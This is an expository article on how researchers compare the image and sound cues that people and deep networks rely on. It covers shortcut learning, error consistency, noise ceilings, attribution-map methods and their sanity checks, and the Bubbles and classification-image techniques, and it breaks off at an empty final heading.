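# Comparing human and deep-network feature importance

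## What it means for people and networks to use the same cues

Feature importance is how much a decision depends on a particular part or property of its input. A person and a deep network (a program that passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, tuned by training on examples) can give a photograph the same label while depending on different parts of it. Psychologists and neuroscientists compare people and networks to find out whether networks are good models of human perception, and engineers do so to find out whether a network will keep working when conditions change.

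A cue is a property of an image or sound that helps an observer decide what it is, such as an outline, a surface pattern or a quick change of frequency. The observer can be a person or a network. In vision, the network is usually an image classifier, which takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In hearing, the network is usually a speech recognizer, which turns recorded speech into text. Many recognizers start from a spectrogram, a picture of sound that shows the energy at each time and frequency, so researchers can ask which patch of it mattered, as they can with a photograph.

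### A right answer from the wrong cue

During 2020, many groups reported networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a classifier on the same kind of data. The positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports an area under the curve above 0.99 on new images from the same sources. (This is the chance that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) On X-rays from other hospitals, the area fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on which of two datasets the network had trained on. Nine other architectures showed the same kind of drop.

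Maps of the pixels that mattered most to the network sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted image edges, arrows and laterality markers, the small letters on an X-ray that show the patient's left or right side. To test whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only a handful had as large an effect. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from signs of disease.

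The marker is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails outside it. It is hard to know in advance how different the new data must be for a shortcut to fail. Some of the differences in how patients stood carried over from one dataset to the other, so part of the 0.70 to 0.76 may also rest on shortcuts, and a test at a new hospital would not expose them. Removing a known shortcut may not help much. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes networks that "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer, with an area under the curve of 0.73. When the researchers removed variables such as the make of the X-ray machine, the networks picked up other patterns.

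### Accuracy, errors, location and combination

"Using the same cues" can mean several things, and studies differ in which of them they measure.

Equal accuracy is the weakest kind of agreement between people and networks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, appeared in the other two corners. An observer could score perfectly by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, and no test on similar pictures could distinguish these rules. People go by shape, but the network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved to other corners.

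Human accuracy depends on the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 vision-language models (networks that answer questions about images) the same 960 questions. People got 67 percent right after an 80-millisecond glimpse and 81 percent when they read the question first and took their time. Thirteen of the models beat the first score, and six beat the second.

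A stricter comparison asks whether two observers fail on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency for this purpose. It starts from the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, $c_{obs}$, and corrects for the overlap that chance alone would produce. For two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

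Suppose a person and a network each get eight of ten photographs right. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they miss the same two photographs, $c_{obs}$ and κ are both 1. If they have no misses in common, $c_{obs}$ is 0.6 and κ is −0.25, even though their accuracy is the same as before.

On images whose shape and texture belong to different objects, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that builds up its response from small local filters. But κ was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system.

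Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, showed that for two equally accurate observers, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently otherwise, to produce their overlap. When accuracies differ, the maximum possible κ is lower. If one observer is right 95 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, κ can reach at most 0.15, however similar their mistakes. Estimates of κ are also noisy, with a 95 percent confidence interval that spans about 0.2 even with 400 trials. When Klein and colleagues reanalyzed earlier data, the gap between people and networks held up, but many reported differences between networks did not.

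In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted images by how hard people find them. Vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors, though they agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. In the *HumanVQA* data, people's errors were concentrated on small details in large images, while the models' errors were spread across many kinds of question.

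Even a κ of 1 would not show which cue an observer uses. The two photographs that both observers miss might be very dark, for example. The person could recognize dogs by the muzzle and the network by the lawn, and darkness would hide both. To tell whether the observers use the same cue, we need to know where the features each relies on are. An importance map gives each point of an image or spectrogram a score for how much the decision depends on it. An explanation method usually produces the map for a network, for instance by taking the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. How far to trust such methods is a separate question. People can make a map by marking the parts they think matter.

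An importance map marks a location, and one location can contain several cues. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Warns AI Often Predicts Gene Mutations by Looking at Unrelated Traits* (2026) describes cancer models that seemed to detect mutations in the BRAF gene but could instead be relying on microsatellite instability, a trait that often accompanies those mutations. A map that highlights the tumor would look reassuring but would not show which of the two the models used.

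Finally, two observers can depend on the same places and still combine them differently. Suppose that for both a person and a network, the muzzle counts for 3 points of evidence, the ears for 2 and the legs for 1. Their maps are identical. But if the person labels the image "dog" at 3 points and the network only at 6, the muzzle alone is enough for the person, while the network needs all three parts. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, call the places an observer depends on the "where" of a visual strategy and the way it combines them the "how". To measure the "how", they revealed between 1 and 100 percent of the important pixels in 200 photographs and gave people 550 milliseconds to decide whether each showed an animal. They plotted accuracy against the share of visible pixels for people and for each network.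 A standard vision transformer (a network in which all patches of the image exchange information) turned visible pixels into correct answers less efficiently than people did.

### Comparing two maps

Gradients and people's clicks give raw scores on different scales, so researchers often compare ranks. For example, researchers could cut a photograph of a dog on a lawn into nine squares and rank them from 1 (least important) to 9 (most important). In this example, Ana and Ben are people, and all the numbers are invented.

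| Map | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Correlation with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 8, 5 | 3, 9, 6 | 1, 7, 2 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 6, 8, 3 | 2, 7, 9 | 5, 4, 1 | 0.60 |
| Network | 2, 6, 1 | 4, 8, 3 | 7, 9, 5 | 0.30 |
| Center only | 2.5, 6.5, 2.5 | 6.5, 9, 6.5 | 2.5, 6.5, 2.5 | 0.77 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ squares without ties, with $d$ the difference between the two ranks of a square,

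$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences between Ana's ranks and the network's add up to 84, so ρ = 1 − 504/720 = 0.30. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The bottom left square, a patch of lawn that Ana ranks last and the network ranks third, contributes 36 of the 84, more than any other square.

Ana and Ben's agreement with each other is only 0.60. Agreement among people serves as a noise ceiling, the highest score a model can be expected to reach, because it would be unreasonable to expect a network to match people better than they match one another. The network's score of 0.30 is 50 percent of that ceiling.

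### Why percentages of the ceiling differ between studies

The trouble is that "agreement among people" depends on how one computes it. Averaging several people's maps cancels some of their individual quirks, so averages agree with each other better than individuals do. If single maps correlate at $r$, and the quirks are independent, the averages of two groups of $k$ people correlate at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

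If ten people's maps correlate at 0.60 in pairs, one person's map correlates at 0.75 with the average of the other nine, and the averages of two groups of five correlate at 0.88. A network whose map correlates at 0.30 with individual people's maps reaches 50, 40 or 34 percent of the ceiling, depending on which of these three correlations is used as the ceiling. The network's correlation rises to 0.36 when its map is compared with the average map of five people, but that is still 41 percent of 0.88.

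All of these methods are in use. *HumanVQA* compares one participant's answers with the majority answer of the others. The resulting κ ranges from 0.37 after a glimpse to 0.63 when participants see the question first and have unlimited time, so the ceiling also depends on viewing conditions. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes two ceilings and interprets them differently. The first is one rater's agreement with the rest, and a model that matches it is as good as a typical person. The second is the reliability of the averaged ratings, which limits how well an ideal model, free of personal noise, could do.

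*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) removes much of the arbitrariness by using the square root of the human data's reliability as the human ceiling. In classical test theory, this square root is the correlation between a noisy measurement and the true value behind it. With this ceiling, the network in the invented example scores 39 percent against both single people (0.30/√0.60) and groups of five (0.364/√0.88).

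The choice of ceiling affects published scores. Fel and colleagues split their participants into random halves, found a mean correlation of 0.66 between the halves' maps, and divided each network's score by it. Their best network scored 38 percent. With the ceiling √(2ρ/(1+ρ)), one of the estimators that *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) analyzes, the denominator would be about 0.89 and the same network would score about 28 percent. The order of the networks within the study would not change, but its percentages are not comparable with those of a study that calculates the ceiling differently.

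### The map that always marks the center

The center-only map in the table ranks squares by their distance from the middle, whatever the photograph shows, yet it correlates with Ana's map at 0.77, better than Ben's does. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and people tend to mark the subject, so the center is a good guess for almost any picture. The center-only map can even exceed a ceiling computed from pairs of people, because it has none of the individual quirks that lower the correlation between two people's maps.

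Any correlation between a network's map and a person's should be compared with a baseline map that is the same for every image. Fel and colleagues used the average of all the human maps, which is brightest near the center. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested matched the human maps better than this average did. For the other half, a positive correlation with people is no evidence that the network uses the same cues as people in a particular image.

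### What the experiments vary

Researchers use several methods to study which cues people and networks use. Some hide or crop parts of an image and record when recognition fails. Others leave the image whole and map what is important to people by asking them to mark what matters or by tracking their eyes. Cue-conflict experiments give an object the texture of another object, while other studies blur, scramble or delete one cue at a time. Researchers can also generate images or sounds that a network treats as equivalent and test whether people do too. Speech researchers apply several of these methods to times and frequencies instead of pixels. Training studies push a network toward human cues to see what else about it changes.

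## How a network's importance map is made, and whether it can be trusted

Researchers have more than a dozen methods for computing a network's importance map, also called an attribution map. Different methods often give different maps for the same network and photograph, so any comparison with people depends partly on the method.

### Maps from gradients

An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $F_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$, the simplest attribution map is the size of its gradient:

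$$M(x) = \left|\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

For each pixel, this is the rate at which the score for "dog", say, changes when the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Gradient maps are often noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of $N$ copies of the image, each with different random noise $g_i$ added. With $\nabla F_c$ standing for the gradient, the average is

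$$\frac{\nabla F_c(x+g_1) + \nabla F_c(x+g_2) + \dots + \nabla F_c(x+g_N)}{N}$$

A gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes. If the score for "dog" is so high that a slightly dimmer muzzle makes no difference, the muzzle's gradient is near zero, even if the network would fail without the muzzle. The integrated gradients method deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplying the sum by the difference between the two images.

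Grad-CAM measures importance at a deeper layer of the network instead of at the pixels. The last layers of a convolutional network contain a stack of feature maps, small grids that show where in the image various learned patterns occur. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The grid is often 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard 224 by 224 image. Such a map can highlight a dog's head but is too coarse to pick out the edge of its ear.

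### Maps from hiding parts of the image

Occlusion covers one region at a time with a gray square and records how far the probability of the class falls. Imagine a photograph cut into four squares that show a dog's ears, its muzzle, its legs and some lawn, and two networks that both label it "dog" with a probability of 0.90. Network A's probability falls to 0.70 without the ears, 0.30 without the muzzle and 0.85 without the legs. Network B's stays at 0.90 as long as either the ears or the muzzle are visible, and otherwise falls to 0.10. (All these numbers are invented.)

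| Map | Ears | Muzzle | Legs | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, occlusion | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Network B, occlusion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network B, random masking | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For Network B, the occlusion map is blank. Covering the muzzle has no effect because the ears are still there, and the reverse.

Random masking gets around this by hiding many regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiplied an image $I$ by $N$ random masks $M_i$, which are 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it does not. They ran the network $f$ on each masked image and averaged the masks, weighted by the network's output:

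$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a simpler reading of the formula, in which the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average output when that pixel is visible. If each square of the dog photograph is visible half the time, three quarters of the masks that show the lawn also show the ears or the muzzle, so the lawn scores 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. The ears and the muzzle each score 0.90.

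Neither of Network B's maps is wrong. Occlusion measures whether a region is necessary when the rest of the image is visible, and RISE measures the average output when the region is visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues drew each mask on a 7-by-7 grid, enlarged it with soft edges and shifted it at random, because switching single pixels on and off can change a network's output erratically. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another.

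LIME also hides random parts of the image, but it first divides the image into patches of similar color and texture. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible, and its coefficients form the map. The map's reliability depends on how well this model fits the network's output. A linear model adds up the contributions of the patches, so it can only approximate an either-or rule like Network B's.

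In each layer of a vision transformer, every patch of the image takes in information from the others according to attention weights. A method called attention rollout multiplies these weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final answer. The calculation does not include the class, so the map for "dog" is the same as the map for "lawn". *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) requires a good map to change with the class, mark pixels that the network relies on, and fall on the object. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks. Rollout's maps were very stable but nearly flat, and their highest point fell inside the box around the object in 64 percent of images, compared with 61 percent for a random point.

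### Testing maps against a randomized network

A map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird may still not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this dependence in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and computed the maps again. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them, though it could only guess on new images. A map that looks the same after either change cannot explain what the original network learned.

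Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave the same maps when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of the bird stayed visible because the method multiplies gradients by the image.

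*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test is a poor way to rank methods. It used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that maps of pure noise get excellent scores on these checks, since two noise maps do not resemble each other. They also noted that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the weights above, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient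 and integrated gradients. A map that never changes when the weights are randomized is still a warning sign, but passing the test is weak evidence that a map is right.

### Testing maps by deletion

A more direct check is to blur or delete what a map marks. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the network's probability as they are removed. A good map makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a lower score is better. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and occlusion 0.142.

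The more common test at the time was whether a map fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a network might recognize a car by the road, and a map that correctly showed this would score badly. This objection is especially important when comparing networks with people, because a researcher who chooses the method with the most human-looking maps has partly decided the result in advance.

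Deletion tests have problems too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes removing the top features from keeping only those features, and the two tests can give conflicting results. Network B's probability stays at 0.90 whether the muzzle is the only part removed or the only part kept. The muzzle is therefore irrelevant by the first measure, even though the network needs nothing else to reach the same probability.

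Edited images are also unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that a network might mistake an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon. The remove-and-retrain test, used in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), avoids this problem by deleting the pixels the map ranks highest from the training images and training a new network on what is left. If the map is good, the new network should do much worse. But it may learn cues that the original network never used.

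A sharp map may not be faithful to what the network uses. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fitted tightly around the fingers, while ordinary Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little more. When only the region that Grad-CAM++ marked was visible, the network's confidence fell by 97 percent on average, because the network was using the rest of the hand.

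A method that works on one network may not work on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each of their eight networks by how often the highest point of the importance map fell inside the object's box, and the rankings correlated at only 0.35 on average. Grad-CAM succeeded in 98 percent of images with ResNet-50 but in 55 percent with one efficient transformer, where a random point would have done better. A standard faithfulness score, which correlates the importance of random sets of pixels with the drop in output when those pixels are changed, was close to zero for every method and so did not distinguish between them.

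### Why some gradient maps look human

A more basic problem is that one can change a logit-gradient map arbitrarily without changing any prediction, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, even if that amount varies with the image. For any function $g(x)$, the logits $F_i(x) + g(x)$ therefore define the same classifier as $F_i(x)$, but their gradients are $\nabla F_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests track probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

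Yet real gradient maps do tend to highlight objects, most clearly in networks with adversarial training, in which the training images contain small changes chosen to fool the network. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed an explanation. Some small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph, such as one of a dog with a slightly longer muzzle. Most add something no camera would record, such as faint static. Training for robustness penalizes sensitivity to both kinds of change. But a network needs sensitivity to the first kind to tell classes apart, and losing sensitivity to the second harms its classification much less. The gradient that remains therefore points mostly toward plausible photographs, and people can recognize something in it.

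Part of this is a theorem. For very small noise, the share of a network's squared response that comes from implausible changes equals the share of its squared gradient that points in those directions. The rest is mostly experimental. Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on small photographs with increasing pressure toward robustness. Sensitivity to implausible changes fell first, and the gradients came to resemble those of an image-generating model. Under too much pressure, sensitivity to plausible changes fell too, and both accuracy and the resemblance declined. They measured this resemblance with another network instead of asking people, and have not proved that robust training must work this way.

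Srinivas and Fleuret had earlier suggested a related reason. A classifier's logits can also serve as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and gradients look more structured when this model is more realistic. Training that made it more realistic did make the gradients more structured, though classification accuracy fell from 78 to 72 percent.

If the explanation by Srinivas and colleagues is right, a human-looking gradient is weaker evidence of human-like cues than it seems. Two networks could use the same cues and give identical answers on every real photograph, yet one could have much more human-looking gradients only because the two respond differently to static.

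### Equally accurate networks with different maps

If a network predicts people's judgments well, we might be able to trust its importance map to show what people based those judgments on. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson tested this idea on judgments of authenticity. They started with 2,400 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how real they looked. They dropped those whose prompts called for unrealistic content, such as illustrations, and kept 1,367.

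The researchers took six pretrained networks, kept their weights fixed and trained a small readout on top of each to predict the average rating. They trained each readout ten times, with different random starting weights and splits of the images. The best predictions came from DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, which learned its features without labels. Their predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.63 and 0.62, nearly 80 percent of the noise ceiling of 0.82. The other four networks' correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.56.

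The ten variants of each network mostly produced similar maps. Grad-CAM maps correlated at 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. The overlap between the top 5 percent of pixels, a stricter measure, was only 0.46 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.41 for DenseNet161, against at least 0.77 for the others. LIME maps correlated at 0.76 to 0.88. But only the readouts differed between variants, so networks trained from scratch might agree less.

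Maps from different networks agreed much less. Grad-CAM maps had low to moderate correlations. The third method was pixel masking, a form of occlusion that centers squares of three sizes on each pixel in turn. Its maps had an average correlation near zero for every pair of networks except VGG16 and VGG19, which are closely related and correlated at 0.35. LIME correlations were also low, and again highest for the VGG pair. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since pixel masking gives very fine-grained maps. For some images, its maps correlated above 0.5.

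The VGG networks also show that agreement between maps can mislead. Their masking and LIME maps agreed best, but the two networks had learned to predict image quality rather than authenticity. People's ratings of authenticity and quality correlated at 0.84. Once Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the contribution of quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while those of the other four networks still correlated at 0.15 to 0.24.

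The underlying problem is that a rating is a single number, which many different cues can predict. Suppose people judge generated portraits by the hands, and portraits with malformed hands usually also have smeared backgrounds. A network that uses only the background will predict the ratings about as well as one that uses the hands. Their maps will differ completely, but we can't tell from their accuracy which one matches people. As with the stars and moons, more pictures of the same kind would not help, but portraits with malformed hands and clean backgrounds would. The real networks seem to use partly different information, because the average prediction of all 60 variants correlated with the ratings at 0.73, better than any network alone.

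### Comparing a human map with a network's map

All this makes it hard to interpret a correlation between people's maps and one attribution map from one trained network. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, gives three possible reasons for a low correlation: the network uses unsuitable regions, the method fails to show which regions it uses, or people are mistaken about which regions matter. The second is a real possibility, because in an experiment by Liu and colleagues that the paper cites, maps of people's eye movements were more faithful to a network than maps from four attribution methods.

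The result can also depend on the kind of image. When Müller and colleagues showed people only the regions that Grad-CAM marked, people could easily classify indoor scenes and landscapes but not objects. With XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, it was the other way round.

High correlations are ambiguous too. Like the center-only map, a map that traces edges can match people's maps regardless of what the network has learned. Running the same comparison on a network with random weights would show how much of the correlation doesn't depend on learning.

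It helps to make importance maps with several methods, especially if one of them ignores the network's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE for this purpose, as a control. If a method designed for a particular architecture is no more faithful than RISE, its access to the internals adds nothing. Repeating the analysis with several seeds and architectures shows whether a result is specific to one training run or one design, or applies to networks more generally. The whole network should be retrained with each seed, not just a readout.

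To check whether the map reflects the network at all, researchers can delete pixels from the same images in the map's order of importance and see whether the network's probability falls faster than when they delete pixels in random order. They can also delete pixels in the order of the human map. If the probability falls as fast as it does with the network's own map, the network depends on the regions people marked, even if the two maps look different.

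The main obstacle is computing time. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, a gradient map took about 0.03 seconds and an occlusion map 11 seconds. Pixel masking took Re Depaolini and Hasson around two hours per image for all 60 variants, so they compared architectures using one variant of each and did not measure how stable the pixel-masking maps were across seeds.

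## Experiments that hide or crop parts of an image

Researchers can't compute a gradient through a person, so to compare people and networks on equal terms, they need something that both produce, such as answers to the same pictures. Long before deep networks, psychologists were disturbing, hiding or cropping a picture differently on each trial, then working out from the answers which parts mattered. These methods require no access to the inside of the observer, so they work on networks too.

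### Classification images

A person might be asked to decide whether a faint letter in visual static is an E or an F, which differ only in the bottom bar. On some trials, the static happens to be brighter where that bar would be, which makes an F look more like an E. If the person relies on the bar, the static there will be brighter on average when they answer "E" than when they answer "F". A classification image maps these differences over the whole picture. This method is a form of reverse correlation, in which researchers add random noise or masks over many trials and relate them to the responses.

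For two signals X and Y, let $\bar N_{XY}$ be the average noise over all trials with signal X and answer Y. The classification image is

$$C = (\bar N_{XX} + \bar N_{YX}) - (\bar N_{XY} + \bar N_{YY})$$

The method began in hearing research in 1971, when Ahumada and Lovell asked people to listen for a tone in noise and related their ratings to the energy at each frequency. Listeners weighted the frequencies differently when the tone was present than when it was absent, which contradicted simple filter models of hearing. Ahumada later used the method in vision research to study how people judge whether two line segments are aligned.

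In *Troubles with bubbles*, Murray and Gold (2004) consider a linear observer that multiplies the picture, point by point, by a stored template $T$, adds up the products and some internal noise, and answers X if the total reaches a criterion. The expected classification image for this observer is $kT$, where $k$ is a constant, so it gives the relative weight of every point in the decision.

People are not linear observers, but Murray and Gold consider the linear model a useful first approximation. Murray's 2011 review, *Classification images*, covers later versions that allow more than two answers, use prior assumptions to reduce the number of unknowns, or detect nonlinear processing.

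### The Bubbles method

*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a method that hides most of an image and shows the rest through small, randomly placed holes. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) used this method to study three judgments about the same ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. Fifteen students had to name each face, fifteen had to say whether it was male or female, and fifteen had to say whether it was expressive.

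The researchers split each photograph into six layers, from coarse to fine detail. The coarsest layer stayed visible as a background. They covered each of the other five with a gray mask and added the layers back together. Each mask had soft-edged round holes, called bubbles, in random places. The researchers adjusted the number of bubbles to keep each person at 75 percent correct. People needed an average of 33 bubbles to name a face, 20 to tell its sex and 15 to judge its expression.

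For every point in every layer, Bonnar and colleagues calculated the fraction of correct answers among the trials on which the point was visible. For a point that makes no difference, this fraction should be about 0.75. A significantly higher fraction means that seeing the point helps. RISE does essentially the same calculation for a network, using the network's output in place of a person's correct answers.

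People used the eyes, mouth and chin to name a face, but the mouth and not the eyes to judge its expression. To judge sex, they used mainly one eye and the coarser layers of the mouth. The best layer for naming a face was finer than the best layer for judging its expression. A person's map thus depends on the question as well as the picture, so a network trained to name faces is a poor match for people judging expressions.

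### From trials to an importance map

Another way to turn the trials into a map is to correlate the visibility of each point with whether the answer was right. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the point's mean visibility on correct and incorrect trials, $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of those trials, and $s$ the standard deviation of its visibility over all trials. The correlation is

$$c = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_0 n_1}{(n_0+n_1)^2}}$$

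and a t-test shows whether it differs from zero:

$$t = c\,\sqrt{\frac{n_0+n_1-2}{1-c^2}}$$

In *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines*, Trinh and Mandel use this estimator for speech in noise, with a significance level of 0.01.

Suppose a person sees a photograph of a dog through bubbles 1,000 times and recognizes it 500 times. Visibility runs from 0 to 1, and the tip of the muzzle has a mean visibility of 0.6 on correct trials and 0.4 on incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then c = (0.2/0.4) × 0.5 = 0.25, and t is about 8.2. With this many trials, a t of about 2.6, or a c of only 0.08, is enough for significance at the 0.01 level.

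Such a low threshold produces false alarms. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so about 500 of them would pass the test by chance even if none mattered. These pixels would tend to form patches because each bubble uncovers many neighboring pixels, and a patch is easy to mistake for a real feature.

The size of c also depends on accuracy. If the person recognized the dog on 900 trials instead of 500, with the same difference in visibility, the square root would be 0.3 instead of 0.5 and c would fall to 0.15. So it makes sense to adjust the difficulty until people and networks are about equally accurate before comparing the size of their correlations.

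### Informative regions and used regions

A region can be missing from a person's map because it contains no useful information or because the person ignores it. Researchers distinguish these cases with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information in the picture. For two known signals in random static, the ideal template is the difference between the signals, which for the letters E and F is the bottom bar.

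In the following invented example, a person uses the left half of the bar and ignores the right half. Static on the middle bar, which both letters share, also influences their judgment.

| Place | Ideal template | Person's template | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom bar, left half | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom bar, right half | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle bar | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A classification image recovers the third column. Comparing it with the second column reveals both of the person's mistakes. Murray and Gold proved that, for an unbiased linear observer, Bubbles recovers only a blurred version of the last column:

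$$E[B] = u + v\; b * b * \big(T \circ (I_X - I_Y)\big)$$

Here $I_X$ and $I_Y$ are the two signals, $\circ$ is pointwise multiplication, $b\,*$ means blurring by the shape of a bubble, and $u$ and $v$ are constants. In the example, the right half of the bottom bar and the middle bar would look the same in a bubbles image, although the person ignores useful information in one and uses worthless information in the other.

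People can use parts of an image that contain no information. In an experiment that Murray and Gold discuss, Gold and colleagues showed people four disks at the corners of an imaginary square, each with a wedge cut out. When the wedges face inward, people see the edges of a square even though the space between the disks is blank. Rotating the disks slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and people had to say which it was. Only the straight edges of the wedges differ between the two versions, but the classification images showed that people used one or two whole sides of the square, including the blank parts.

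Natural images have no simple ideal template, but researchers can still build a benchmark. Bonnar and colleagues wrote a program that compared the visible pieces of a face with the same pieces of stored photographs and chose the best match. They added static to keep its accuracy at 75 percent. The program's maps of which regions mattered agreed only partly with people's, so people were not just using the regions where the photographs differed most.

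An ideal observer also helps interpret agreement between people and a network. If the bottom bar is the only informative part of the image, every competent observer will use it, so a shared preference for the bar is weak evidence that people and the network process letters alike. Agreement on the blank side of an illusory square would be much more surprising, because there is no information there to use.

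### Do bubbles change what people look for?

Like Network B in the earlier example, people may be able to recognize a dog from either its ears or its muzzle. A person might look only at the muzzle when the whole dog is visible, but use the ears when a mask covers the muzzle. A bubbles image would then highlight both the ears and the muzzle.

Murray and Gold found this effect in a version of the disk task in which all the wedges faced the same way, so no square appeared. With static over the whole picture, all eight people in the earlier experiments had relied on a single disk. When three students saw the picture through about 30 bubbles, they all used two or three disks. With the wedges facing inward, one of the three used a single disk instead of a whole side of the square. The blank parts of the sides could never show up in a bubbles image, because uncovering a blank area reveals nothing.

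Gosselin and Schyns defended their method with experiments on faces, in which people seemed to use similar strategies with bubbles and with static. Murray and Gold's *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004) objects that finding no change of strategy in one task does not undo the evidence of a change in another. One of the new experiments also used 400 to 700 tiny bubbles, while earlier studies had used around 25 larger ones. With hundreds of tiny bubbles, some part of every feature is nearly always visible, so people have less reason to change strategy.

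Murray and Gold suggested a gentler mask that raises or lowers the contrast of each pixel by around 10 percent and leaves the whole picture visible. For a linear observer, this mask would give the same information as bubbles. Until someone shows that people use the same strategy in a given task with bubbles as with the whole picture, it is safest to read a bubbles image as a map of what people can use when little else is available.

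### Networks as observers

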